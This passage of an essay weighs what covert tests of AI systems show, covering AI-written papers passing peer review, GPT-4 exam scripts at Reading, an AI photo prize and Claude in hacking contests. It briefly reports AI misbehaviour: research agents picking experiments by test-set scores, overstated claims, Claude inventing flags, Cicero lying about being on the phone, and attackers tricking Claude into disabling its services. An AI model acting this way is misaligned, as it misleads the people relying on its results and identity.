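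Sokal's distinction between the fact of publication and the content of the article is useful for AI papers too. Whatever the reviewers decide, the tester can release the paper, code and data for specialists to examine. Sakana AI's team found the flaw in its own workshop paper by inspecting the code.

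## What an accepted paper shows about the AI that wrote it

An acceptance is evidence that an AI system is good only if a worse system would have been less likely to get one. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If good systems got 90% of their papers into some journal and poor systems got 80% in, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and an acceptance would be very weak evidence that a system was good.

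The AI Scientist's team published the numbers needed to interpret its result at an ICLR workshop. The team submitted three papers, one of which passed review, and the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions.

### One acceptance in three at a 70% workshop

If the system's three papers were as good as the workshop's ordinary submissions, each would have a 70% chance of acceptance. The chance that all three would fail would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97.3%. If the papers were much worse and each had only a 30% chance, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and the chance of at least one acceptance would still be 65.7%.

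So the headline that an AI-written paper passed peer review is only about 1.5 times as likely with the better system as with the worse one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 60% confident in the better system.

But the team learned that one paper passed and the other two did not. If the papers matched ordinary ones, each had a 70% chance of passing, and the probability of this result is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 18.9%. If each had a 30% chance, the probability is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44.1%. Both calculations multiply by 3 because any of the three papers could have been the one that passed.

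| Papers accepted out of three | Probability if each has a 70% chance | Probability if each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| One | 18.9% | 44.1% |
| Two | 44.1% | 18.9% |
| Three | 34.3% | 2.7% |

The full result is therefore 2.3 times as likely if the papers were worse than the workshop's usual submissions. The same person should now be 70% confident that the system is the worse one. The headline is true, but on its own it supports the opposite conclusion.

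This calculation assumes that the three decisions were independent and that every paper had the same chance of acceptance, although the papers were on different subjects and probably differed in quality. It uses the workshop's overall acceptance rate as an ordinary paper's chance. It counts the successful paper as accepted, although the organisers only thought acceptance likely and never made a formal decision. It also doesn't account for the reviewers knowing that some papers came from an AI, which may have made them harsher.

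The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of 30% for the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a very bad system whose papers each have a 5% chance of acceptance, the probability of exactly one acceptance is 13.5%, and the result slightly favours the ordinary-paper hypothesis, by 1.4 to 1. One success in three therefore fits best with a system of intermediate ability, and is mild evidence against both a very bad system and one that matches the workshop's human contributors.

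If the better system's papers are accepted 70% of the time and the worse system's 30%, each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the better system by 7/3, and each rejection divides them by 7/3. Autoscience's system Carl had three of its first four workshop papers accepted, which by this rule favours the better system by 5.4 to 1, so the company had a point when it compared its record with Sakana AI's. But the rule only works if Carl's workshops also accepted about 70% of ordinary papers, and Carl's papers seem to have gone to a track that was meant to be inclusive. If that track accepted 90% of ordinary papers and 70% of poor ones, three acceptances in four would slightly favour the poor ones. We can't tell which calculation is right without knowing the track's acceptance rate.

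### How often reviewers disagree

Whether a paper is accepted depends partly on chance, because different reviewers often reach different decisions about the same paper. Two large experiments have measured how often they disagree.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the AI conference NeurIPS, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

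The NeurIPS chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed about 203, or 23%. If both had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Reviewing was therefore more consistent than a lottery, but by less than most authors would hope. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

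More recent figures are similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used a statistical model of public scores and decisions, rather than an experiment, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed about 20–25% of papers at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend over time. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 results, one version predicted too much agreement, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

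The 2021 experiment also gives a rough likelihood ratio for a single acceptance at a selective conference. A committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other committee accepted and 14.9% of those it rejected, so the ratio is 3.3. That is useful evidence, and much stronger than the workshop headline's 1.5. But since most submissions fail, one acceptance only raises the chance that a second committee would accept the paper from about 23% to about 49%.

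Reviewers disagree partly because they value different things. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also found that higher scores went with more citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if the conclusion is right, acceptance is stronger evidence that an AI-written paper isn't bad than that it is excellent.

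Both experiments took place at a main conference, and a workshop may be less consistent. The AI Scientist's successful paper had three reviews and no meta-review. The team published two of the reviews, which Yamada and colleagues reprint, and they do not inspire much confidence. One reviewer gave the paper a 6 and chose a confidence rating meaning it was "quite likely" that they had not understood central parts of it. The other gave it a 7 and described the method as acting on the network's hidden states, which hold a running summary of the input so far, but the code applied it to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. The reviewer can hardly be blamed for this mistake, because the paper's wording was unclear.

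A different reviewer could easily have changed the outcome. The blogger nightingal3 gave the paper a 2. If that score had replaced one of the 6s, the average would have fallen from 6.33 to 5. The blogger knew that an AI had written the paper, so the 2 may be lower than the score an unsuspecting reviewer would have given.

### Drafts and submissions that nobody hears about

Noise in reviewing helps anyone who can try many times and report only the successes. If a company quietly sends out ten papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, it has a 65.1% chance of getting at least one accepted. If it instead sent five papers that a selective conference had already rejected, it would have a 55% chance at the 14.9% acceptance rate from NeurIPS. Its announcement would look the same as one from a company that had sent a single excellent paper.

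Suppose the battery team had tried nine other journals before one accepted its paper. The acceptance letter would still be genuine, but it would lose most of its value as evidence. The arithmetic would differ a little from that for independent decisions, because all ten journals would be judging the same paper. They may all reject a paper with an obvious flaw, but at least one will probably accept a borderline paper.

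Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three submissions and stating that they had tried no other venue. People did select before submission, choosing the ideas and the best manuscript for each. In their first report on the experiment, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out.

If the team picked papers for their scientific quality, human judgement helped get a paper accepted. The 2025 report mentions a careful inspection of each manuscript's "overall coherence and scientific quality", but the later article in Nature lists less demanding criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea required, and whether the formatting was correct.

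The team replies that without the selection the same papers would have existed, along with others, but producing them all would have taken more resources. This is true, and it supports the claim that the system can write such a paper, but it does not make the three papers typical of what the system writes. If a system produces an acceptable draft one time in ten, a team that can recognise an acceptable draft will find at least one among ten drafts 65.1% of the time. The team can then submit it with a good chance of acceptance and no rejections to report. The same calculation applies to ten secret submissions. Discarding drafts privately burdens reviewers much less than submitting them all, but it exaggerates the system's reliability just as much.

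AI systems also select results without anyone asking them to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found this in AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, the two systems that seem to have invented datasets. Both chose which experiments to report using a score that included results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check. Both favoured experiments that did well on this data even when their other results were weak. A paper written this way can report a lucky run as a finding, and its reviewers don't see the other runs.

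Reviewers have little chance of noticing such faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, and it was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. Human experts might do better from the paper alone, but most of the evidence isn't in it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Testers can publish these without waiting for a rule, and should also report how many drafts they discarded.

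### Zochi at ACL 2025

Zochi's later paper, in the main proceedings of ACL, a computational-linguistics conference, is a more impressive result than any of the workshop papers. ACL 2025 received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%, and another 1,392 for a second tier called Findings. If a typical submission has a 20% chance of reaching the main conference and a weak system's paper has a 5% chance, acceptance there has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the paper being typical rather than weak.

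Intology adds in *Zochi publishes a paper* that the meta-review gave the paper a 4, which put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. A high score is some evidence of quality, but the NeurIPS experiment suggests that it is weaker evidence than one would expect. In 2021 the two committees made 54 selections of papers for talks and other special attention, and in 26 of those cases (48%) the other committee rejected the paper. That rate is only slightly lower than the rate for accepted papers in general. The committees based these selections partly on how widely a paper would appeal and not just on its scores, so the comparison with Zochi's paper is loose.

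It is harder to say how much of the success belongs to Zochi. According to Intology, people supplied only the general topic, new ways to get chatbots to break their safety rules. Zochi then found the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, corrected formatting and small writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the rebuttal to reviewers' criticisms without using Zochi. Luo and colleagues describe human checks as integral to both Zochi and Carl, with experts approving the work after the idea, experiment and writing stages.

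There is nothing wrong with any of this, and reviewers should want careful checking. But Intology also calls Zochi the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank, and "independently" is hard to reconcile with a rebuttal that people wrote.

Intology says that it submitted only one paper, because it thought this one valuable enough. That rules out a batch of hidden submissions to ACL, but the company presumably still chose the paper from whatever Zochi had produced. It had unusually good information for that choice, because an ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version, and the workshop's reviewers had in effect screened the idea for ACL. Zochi then improved the method and ran more experiments.

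The announcement contains nothing about telling ACL's organisers or reviewers that an AI had done the research. Intology recommends thanking AI systems in the acknowledgements, but anonymous reviewers may not see those. If the reviewers didn't know, prejudice against AI work could not have lowered the score, which makes the result easier to interpret as a judgement of the paper, whatever one thinks of the ethics.

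*The AI Scientist* (2026), a blog post from Canada's Vector Institute, where one of the AI Scientist's creators is a faculty member, states that no AI-generated paper has yet met the standard for a main conference. It appeared in July 2026, more than a year after Intology announced Zochi's paper. The writers may have overlooked Zochi, or may think that a paper with this much human help isn't AI-generated. On a strict definition they could be right. It seems fairer to say that an AI system did most of the research for an ACL paper, which people chose, checked and defended. The acceptance is good evidence of what Intology's staff and Zochi could do together in 2025, and weaker evidence of what Zochi could have done alone.

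### Later papers and what judged them

Sakana AI describes its next conference paper much more modestly, stressing that human researchers produced it using an AI system as a tool. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper, which is about training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Sakana AI submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a talk. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. It was the only paper from the system that Sakana AI submitted to the conference.

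The team measured its own contribution unusually carefully. People chose the research direction, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid solution. The system proposed and tested the methods and wrote a first manuscript. People then inserted the equivalent of 664 words and deleted 405 before submission, or 17.5% and 10.7% of the manuscript's original length.

Some of these edits were short but important. The system had written that its method significantly outperformed the standard one. People ran the appropriate statistics and changed the claim to say that the two performed equally well. They also removed citations that did not support the text and cited the original work on the method, which the system had left out. These corrections made the paper more accurate but may not have made it easier to publish, given how much the orthopaedic reviewers preferred a positive result. Reviewers might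 have liked the uncorrected version just as well, in which case a tester who submitted it would have had a paper accepted with a false claim in it.

Lange and colleagues do not give ALIFE's acceptance rate, so there is no base rate to compare the acceptance with. The acceptance is weak evidence of what an AI system can do alone, and the team doesn't present it as evidence of that. It is better evidence that researchers can get useful help from such a system on an unusual topic.

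Agents4Science has a known acceptance rate of 19%, but its "AI-written" papers also varied widely in how much AI contributed. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes another AI research system, reports that only five of the 48 accepted papers were fully AI-generated, one of them Denario's own. Calculating a success rate for fully AI-generated papers would require knowing how many of the rejected papers were also fully AI-generated.

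AI reviewers can provide evidence about many papers instead of one. One accepted 91.9% of the papers in *ScientistTwo* (2026), and another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, judged that 72.1% met a high standard. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting the Stanford tool in isolation. Other AI reviewers have also been lenient. The one that Yamada and colleagues built for the AI Scientist would have accepted 52% of the rejected 2025 ICLR papers in their sample. The comparable figure for human committees at NeurIPS was 17%.

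*MLReplicate* (2026) is more informative because it used both automated and human review and reported every paper. Several AI research systems produced 37 papers, and the automated reviewers of a conference on AI scientists accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten and were much more critical. A company that reported only the ten acceptances could have made the result look impressive.

Human reviewers have also rejected recent AI work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had published on the same topics scored two papers by AI agents 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They complained of unmotivated experiments, a lack of novelty and impenetrable prose. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have lowered the scores. Two rejections, like two acceptances, are also too few to support general claims. NeurIPS committees rejected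 half of the papers that parallel committees accepted, so an AI system as good as the average successful author would still get many rejections.

These results can go out of date quickly. Lange and colleagues found that newer models tended to earn higher scores, although an AI reviewer gave those scores. The workshop papers of early 2025 are therefore poor evidence about the systems of late 2026, whether they are seen as a success or a failure.

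### When one success is enough

Defenders of these demonstrations can reply that they were meant to show what an AI system can do, not how reliably it does it. One AI-written paper that passes peer review refutes the claim that no AI system can write such a paper, however many failures came before it. The AI Scientist team's stated aim was to show that this was possible, and by that standard its experiment succeeded.

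The reply is right as long as the AI really did the work and the claim is only that its paper can pass review. Passing review doesn't show that the research is good, because bad papers also pass, as SCIgen's did. To show that an AI can do good research, a tester needs an accepted paper that also holds up when specialists inspect it with access to the code. The AI Scientist's paper did only moderately well on that test. The team found the overlap between training and test data, and judged the paper a borderline acceptance for a workshop.

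A gatekeeper often needs to know only that an AI-written paper can pass review. A journal can decide whether to require code and logs with AI-generated papers without knowing the precise success rate. If somebody submitted a thousand papers from a system whose papers pass only 10% of the time, about a hundred would still be published, and the journal's reviewers would have to read the other nine hundred as well. An editor should therefore take a successful covert test seriously even if the company that ran it hid its failures.

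A researcher who wants to rely on the system, however, may lose more time than it saves if nine in ten of its papers are bad and only an expert can tell which. Intology calls Zochi the first "PhD-level agent", which is a more demanding claim because it implies that the system is reliable. The company points out that most doctoral students in computer science work for several years before they publish at a conference like ACL. But by then a student has usually also learned to answer reviewers and to tell a good result from a bad one independently. Intology's staff answered the reviewers for Zochi, and its work went through three rounds of approval.

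Measuring reliability takes more papers. If a system sent ten to a workshop like the AI Scientist's, seven passes would favour the 70% hypothesis over the 30% one by about 30 to 1, and three passes would favour the 30% hypothesis just as strongly. Reviewing ten papers would take 60 to 120 hours, at three reviews per paper and two to four hours per review. Running a test this large without the reviewers' agreement is therefore much harder to justify than running one that only shows what is possible.

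## Secret AI entries in exams and contests

Because everyone attempts the same questions, exams and hacking contests provide a human comparison group, which most tests of journals lack. The comparison can still mislead, and rivals in a contest may lose a prize or a place to the AI.

### The University of Reading's exam test of 2023

In the summer of 2023, psychologists at the University of Reading in England secretly entered AI-written answers in their own university's undergraduate exams. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the university's technology staff set up accounts for 33 invented students. The psychologists used these accounts to submit 63 scripts across five psychology modules, two first-year, two second-year and one third-year. Real students submitted 1,134, so about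 one script in 19 was written by AI.

Students took all five exams at home and could use their books and the internet. For three exams, they had two and a half hours to answer four out of six questions in up to 200 words each. For the other two, they had eight hours to write a single 1,500-word essay.

The researchers gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, one standard instruction for each format. They asked for 160 words per short answer, because the model tended to write too much, and 2,000 words per essay, because it tended to write too little. If an essay still came out short, they told the model to continue and pasted the pieces together without smoothing the transitions. They deleted stray reference lists and added minimal formatting. For one essay, they chose the object to discuss, a revolving door, and supplied a picture of it. They made no other changes to the text and discarded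 no answers, so the results show GPT-4's ordinary output, which most of the accepted AI papers cannot show.

The markers were academic staff and paid PhD students, who saw anonymous scripts that looked like all the others. They did not know about the test, but they were aware that students might submit AI-written answers. ChatGPT was in the news daily, and the school had told markers to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the module, or cited sources that did not support their claims. Some markers had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts.

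Even so, they flagged only four of the 63 AI scripts for any poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. This gives the headline result that 94% of the AI scripts went undetected, or 97% if only flags that mention AI count as detection. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Scarfe and colleagues think the 6% detection rate they found probably overstates how often markers catch real cheats, who can edit the text before handing it in.

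The study does not report how many of the 1,134 real scripts the markers flagged, so it is unclear whether they could tell AI scripts from real ones at all. If they also flagged 6% of the real scripts, their suspicions had nothing to do with whether an AI had written the script.

#### The grades

On average, the AI scripts scored a little more than five percentage points higher than the students' scripts, or just over half a degree class. In one first-year module the gap was nearly a full class. Only 16% of student scripts scored above the AI's median grade in the same module. These figures exclude the four scripts that markers flagged.

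The study's most quoted figure on grades is an 83.4% chance of the AI scripts outperforming the students. This figure compares groups of scripts, not one AI script with one student. For each module, the researchers drew a random group of student scripts, equal in number to the AI scripts, and checked whether the AI scripts had the higher median grade. They repeated this 100,000 times. The AI scripts had the higher median in nearly every draw for four of the modules and in 19% of draws for the final-year module, which gives an average of about 83% across the five.

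Scarfe and colleagues say the final-year result is consistent with AI struggling with more abstract reasoning, but they are wary of reading much into it because GPT-4 wrote only three scripts for that module. They are right to be cautious. A random group of three students would have done at least as badly 19% of the time, so the result could easily be bad luck.

Some of the students' answers may also have been written with AI. The exams were unsupervised, and the researchers find it hard to believe that students were not already using AI widely. If some students handed in good AI answers, the measured gap understates GPT-4's lead over students who worked alone. The researchers also suggest that students may have made AI answers worse by editing them.

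The test is more than three years old, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The grades are therefore a poor guide to today's models, which would probably do better, particularly in the final-year module. It is harder to guess how many AI scripts markers would now catch, because the text has improved but markers have also had three more years of reading it. A new blind test would be most useful for answering that question, and it should also count how many real scripts markers flag.

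#### Permission, and the risk to real students

The lead of the university's ethics committee read the full protocol and decided that the project was a quality assurance exercise, so it did not need a research ethics submission. The researchers then consulted the pro-vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans, the co-chairs of a committee on teaching and the head of their school, who all approved. The project was therefore an authorised blind test, but the markers, unlike the AI Scientist's workshop reviewers, had no notice and no chance to opt out.

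However, the university paid for extra marking to cover the fake scripts, so the complaint about unpaid labour does not apply. After analysing the data, the researchers invited all the markers to two sessions, chaired by the head of school, to explain the study and hear their views. By the researchers' account, the markers were very supportive. They may well have been, but it is harder to object in front of one's own head of school.

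Markers graded each script against a fixed scale, so the AI scripts did not directly take good marks from real students. They could still have affected students' marks through moderation, in which a second member of staff looks at the overall level of marks and reads a sample of scripts. A cluster of high-scoring AI scripts could make a marker look generous, and the moderator might then press for lower marks. The effect was probably small because only about 5% of the scripts were AI-written, but Scarfe and colleagues do not say whether anyone removed the fake marks before moderation. Anyone repeating the test should remove them.

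### Boris Eldagsen at the Sony World Photography Awards

In December 2022, as a test, the Berlin artist Boris Eldagsen entered an AI-generated image, *The Electrician*, in the Creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' Open competition. He did not need anyone's approval for the test. The image looks like a 1940s portrait of two women. Eldagsen had made it with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, by describing what he wanted, erasing parts for the program to fill in again, and extending the frame.

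Boris Eldagsen told Scientific American, in *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, that he wanted to know whether competition organisers had considered that people might send in AI images. He entered three competitions, giving each only the image and its title, and became a finalist in all of them. He also hoped to push organisers into creating separate competitions for AI images.

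Eldagsen's deception of the organisers ended earlier than most accounts suggest. *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (Eldagsen, 2023) gives a dated chronology with extracts from his emails. The organisers told him on 2 March that he had won his category. He replied the next day that his work had shifted towards AI generators and that he wanted to explain the background of the image to avoid misunderstandings. On 7 March they told him he could keep the award.

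The organisers announced the winners on 14 March, and Eldagsen described on his website how he had made the image. He says that when journalists asked the organisers whether it was AI work, the press office sent them a general statement about photography's ability to adapt. Eldagsen's website and the interviews he gave over the next few weeks made clear that he had used AI, but the awards' own pages did not.

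On 13 April Eldagsen went on stage uninvited at the London ceremony and refused the prize. He said that "AI is not photography" and that the two should not compete in an award like this. He said he had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images, and had concluded that they were not. By the next day his image was gone from the awards' website and the exhibition.

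An update to PetaPixel's *Artist Refuses Prize After His AI Image Wins at Top Photo Contest* (2023) includes the organisers' reply. They said Eldagsen had told them the image was "co-created" with AI. They also said that, given his warranties, it met the criteria of a category open to experimental methods. In a passage quoted by MiNDFOOD, they added that he had later admitted "deliberate attempts at misleading us", that this invalidated his warranties, and that they could no longer have a constructive dialogue with him.

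Eldagsen called this nonsense. He wrote that he had suggested a public discussion three times and had then waited 22 days for interview questions that never came. He also denied that the organisers had known the image was AI work, although by his own account he had explained it at length to one of their assistants. Both sides could be partly right if the assistant never passed the message on. The press officer's email to him on 14 March asked for any further information about the image, which suggests that the assistant had not done so.

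His own accounts do not fully agree either. He later said in Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* that he learned of his selection in mid-February and immediately gave the organisers a choice between disqualifying him and holding a discussion. His chronology dates the news to 2 March, and the extracts he quotes from his reply suggest a discussion but do not include the offer to be disqualified.

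The test did show that the competition was unprepared. Its rules allowed "any device", by Eldagsen's account, and he could enter without saying how he had made the image. But the test is poor evidence that the judging failed, because nobody had asked the judges to look for AI, and the organisers were content to leave the award in place after he told them he had used it. He thought someone who worked with AI images daily could have spotted this one from its uneven colour and the fingers.

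Eldagsen's case is also weak evidence about DALL-E 2's own ability. He had been a photographer for about 30 years, and he reworked each image in this series 20 to 40 times. Reaching the final in all three competitions he entered is more impressive than winning one, but it mostly shows what an experienced artist could do with the program in 2022.

### Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions

Hacking contests usually have right answers, whereas judges of photographs can disagree about what is good. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), each challenge hides a piece of text called a flag. Teams find the flag by, for example, breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a program, and submit it for points. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), student teams instead defend a computer network against professional hackers working for the organisers.

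Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that it had been "quietly entering" its model in such contests throughout 2025. It listed seven, including two in which Claude solved nothing.

| Contest in 2025 | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier (February) | 10th of 28 | Network defence |
| PicoCTF (March) | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human (March) | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
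| Western Regional CCDC, regional final (March) | 6th of 9 | Network defence |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Not given | None |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier (April) | Not given | None |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (June) | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Publishing the failures makes the successes more informative. Claude failed at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest capture-the-flag contests, and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. According to the abstract of *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, a talk by the Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas (2025), Claude made up flags there when it got stuck.

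#### What organisers and rivals knew

At least one of Claude's seven entries was open, although "quietly" suggests that it competed in disguise. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran that contest with the research group Palisade to set AI agents against people. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that the organisers invited two leading AI companies and that one accepted. That company played as "FCT" and came 30th, with 19 of 20 challenges solved. Claude had the same result, so FCT was almost certainly Anthropic. Other teams may not have known which company was behind the name, but they had entered a contest advertised as humans against AI.

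The CCDC organisers must also have known. In the qualifier, their hackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the student teams. In the regional final, Claude did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, because nobody could reproduce the students' exact setup for it. Claude came tenth in the qualifier and the final had nine teams, so the organisers may have given Claude a place of its own.

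What the students knew is less clear. Qweary (2026), who was on the attacking team at the same regional final a year later, believed that the 2026 event was the first live, sanctioned competition with an all-AI defending team (*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*). Claude had played in 2025, so its entry can't have been common knowledge. But 2026 was Qweary's first year on an attacking team, and others may have been better informed.

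The PicoCTF entry looks most like a covert one. Carnegie Mellon University runs the contest mainly for school pupils, although anybody aged 13 or over can play. In Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, Lucas says he was in a hotel when he realised the contest had started and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges, so he pasted the first one into the chatbot. This does not sound like an entry he had arranged with the organisers.

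Whether Lucas broke the rules depends on how one reads them. picoCTF's *Competition Rules* for 2025 set no limit on the tools that a team could use, but also required participants to "solve the problems themselves". Asking a chatbot about one step of a puzzle is using a tool, but it is a stretch to say the same of handing over the whole puzzle. Carnegie Mellon does not seem to have minded. *INI Students and Alumni Propel Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team*, a university news article (Cunningham and Lybrand, 2025), calls Claude "a unique competitor" and mentions its picoCTF entry without criticism. It may have helped that Lucas is a Carnegie Mellon graduate.

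Anthropic does not say what it told the organisers of the remaining three contests. Airbnb's contest was by invitation only, so Airbnb presumably knew that Anthropic would take part, though perhaps not that Claude would be doing the work.

The company would have lost little by telling every organiser. A CTF flag is either right or wrong, so scorers cannot mark an AI down out of prejudice.

### Cicero's unwitting opponents

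Secrecy matters more in a game where players act according to who they think their opponents are. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and form alliances that they often break. Meta built an AI called Cicero to play it. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games on the website webDiplomacy between August and October 2022 and exchanged messages with 82 human opponents.

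The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players. Nobody told the people in these 40 games that one of their opponents was an AI until Meta did so after the research had ended. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but this did not expose the AI.

Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, which Meta described as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison slightly overstates Cicero's lead, because the seven players in a game share 100%, so when one does well, the other six must average less. An ordinary player would average 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result.

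These players gave up more time than the reviewers of any AI paper. A game took up to two hours, so six opponents in each of 40 games could have spent 480 hours in total. Unlike the reviewers, they got what they came for, which was a proper game. The better objection is that they spent that time confiding in, bargaining with and sometimes trusting what they took to be a person. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, recount that Cicero once dropped out for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Submitting an exam script written by GPT-4 deceives the marker about who wrote it, but does not involve lying in answer to a direct question.

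Meta had a serious reason for keeping the secret, because six people who know that the seventh is a machine may gang up on it or test it with odd messages. The openly announced Claude team at the 2026 CCDC regional final received such messages. Qweary describes how Claude printed a boastful letter to the attackers, who wrote back hinting that it should look more closely at some of its services and files. Claude then began shutting down its own services because it believed they were compromised. Later an attacker urged it to point a "space laser" at another team.

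These attacks help test whether Claude can safely defend a real network, because real criminals will also try to trick an AI. But they spoil any comparison of its technical skill with a student team's. Cicero's testers wanted to compare it with people, so secrecy served their purpose. However, they could probably have kept most of the benefit of secrecy by telling everyone who joined the league that any game might include an AI.

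### What a placing measures

An AI's rank in a contest also depends on who else enters. PicoCTF drew many school pupils, and 3,927 of its 10,460 teams solved nothing. Claude was in the top 3% of all teams but the top 5% of those that solved at least one challenge. At Hack The Box, the best AI team finished 20th. According to Petrov and Volkov, this put it in the top 5% of teams that registered and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

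The choice of challenges matters even more. For the Hack The Box contest, the organisers picked puzzles that an AI could work on without connecting to other machines, and set the difficulty so that an older agent would solve about half. An agent that Palisade had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, came 21st. A week later Palisade entered the same agent in a larger Hack The Box contest, Cyber Apocalypse, where about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which the agent was not designed to do. It solved five of 62 challenges and came 2,496th. A company that reported only one of these placings could make the same agent look excellent or hopeless.

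AI systems also gain from rules that reward speed. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and fell to 39th. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the top AI agent at Hack The Box ranked sixth overall during the first three hours, before its makers paused it. It finished 20th. Both the early and the final placings are accurate, but the early ones mostly measure how fast an AI solves the easier challenges.

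An AI can also lose places on speed for reasons unrelated to its ability. Lucas was moving into a new flat when the Hack The Box contest began, and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would otherwise have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

Claude was fast partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once. Human teams also divide the work, but the rules usually limit their size. PicoCTF allowed five people to a team, while an AI company can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for. At the national CCDC final in April 2026, which Claude entered openly, each student team had eight members and Anthropic's had up to 32 agents. Claude finished seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The result is a fair measure of what a company could deploy, but not of how one copy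 of Claude compares with one student.

An AI can also produce many answers of poor quality. Qweary believes that Claude answered more of the organisers' business tasks at the 2026 regional final than all the student teams combined. But the organisers judged more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete, and it came fifth of nine.

Exams avoid most of these problems. GPT-4 gained nothing by finishing an essay in a minute, and each of its scripts was judged separately, like a student's. But exam marks depend on judgement, as photography prizes do, and markers may reward fluent writing more than understanding. Fluent writing helps less in a hacking contest, where entrants must find the correct flag. The Reading study is strong evidence that GPT-4 could earn good marks in these exams, but weaker evidence that it understood psychology better than the students.

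The human comparison group is also disappearing. By 2026 many CTF teams were using AI agents, and the organisers of UMassCTF said that some did so only because their rivals did. *Breaking BOTS*, a talk described by the Chaos Computer Club, covers agents that solved most of a day-long security contest in under ten minutes, and says that organisers cannot detect them. A ban does not restore a purely human field if people can ignore it, and LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says that no ban can be enforced absolutely. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former member of a leading international team concludes that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly. Claude's placings in early 2025 may therefore be among the last that compare an AI with mostly unaided people.

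They are also out of date as a measure of AI. When Lucas began, Anthropic's most advanced available model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported in April that AI still could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests by itself, but had apparently solved the cryptography challenges at one of them, hxp, in December 2025. Models have improved a good deal since April, so Claude's two zeros should not reassure anybody.

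### What the other entrants could lose

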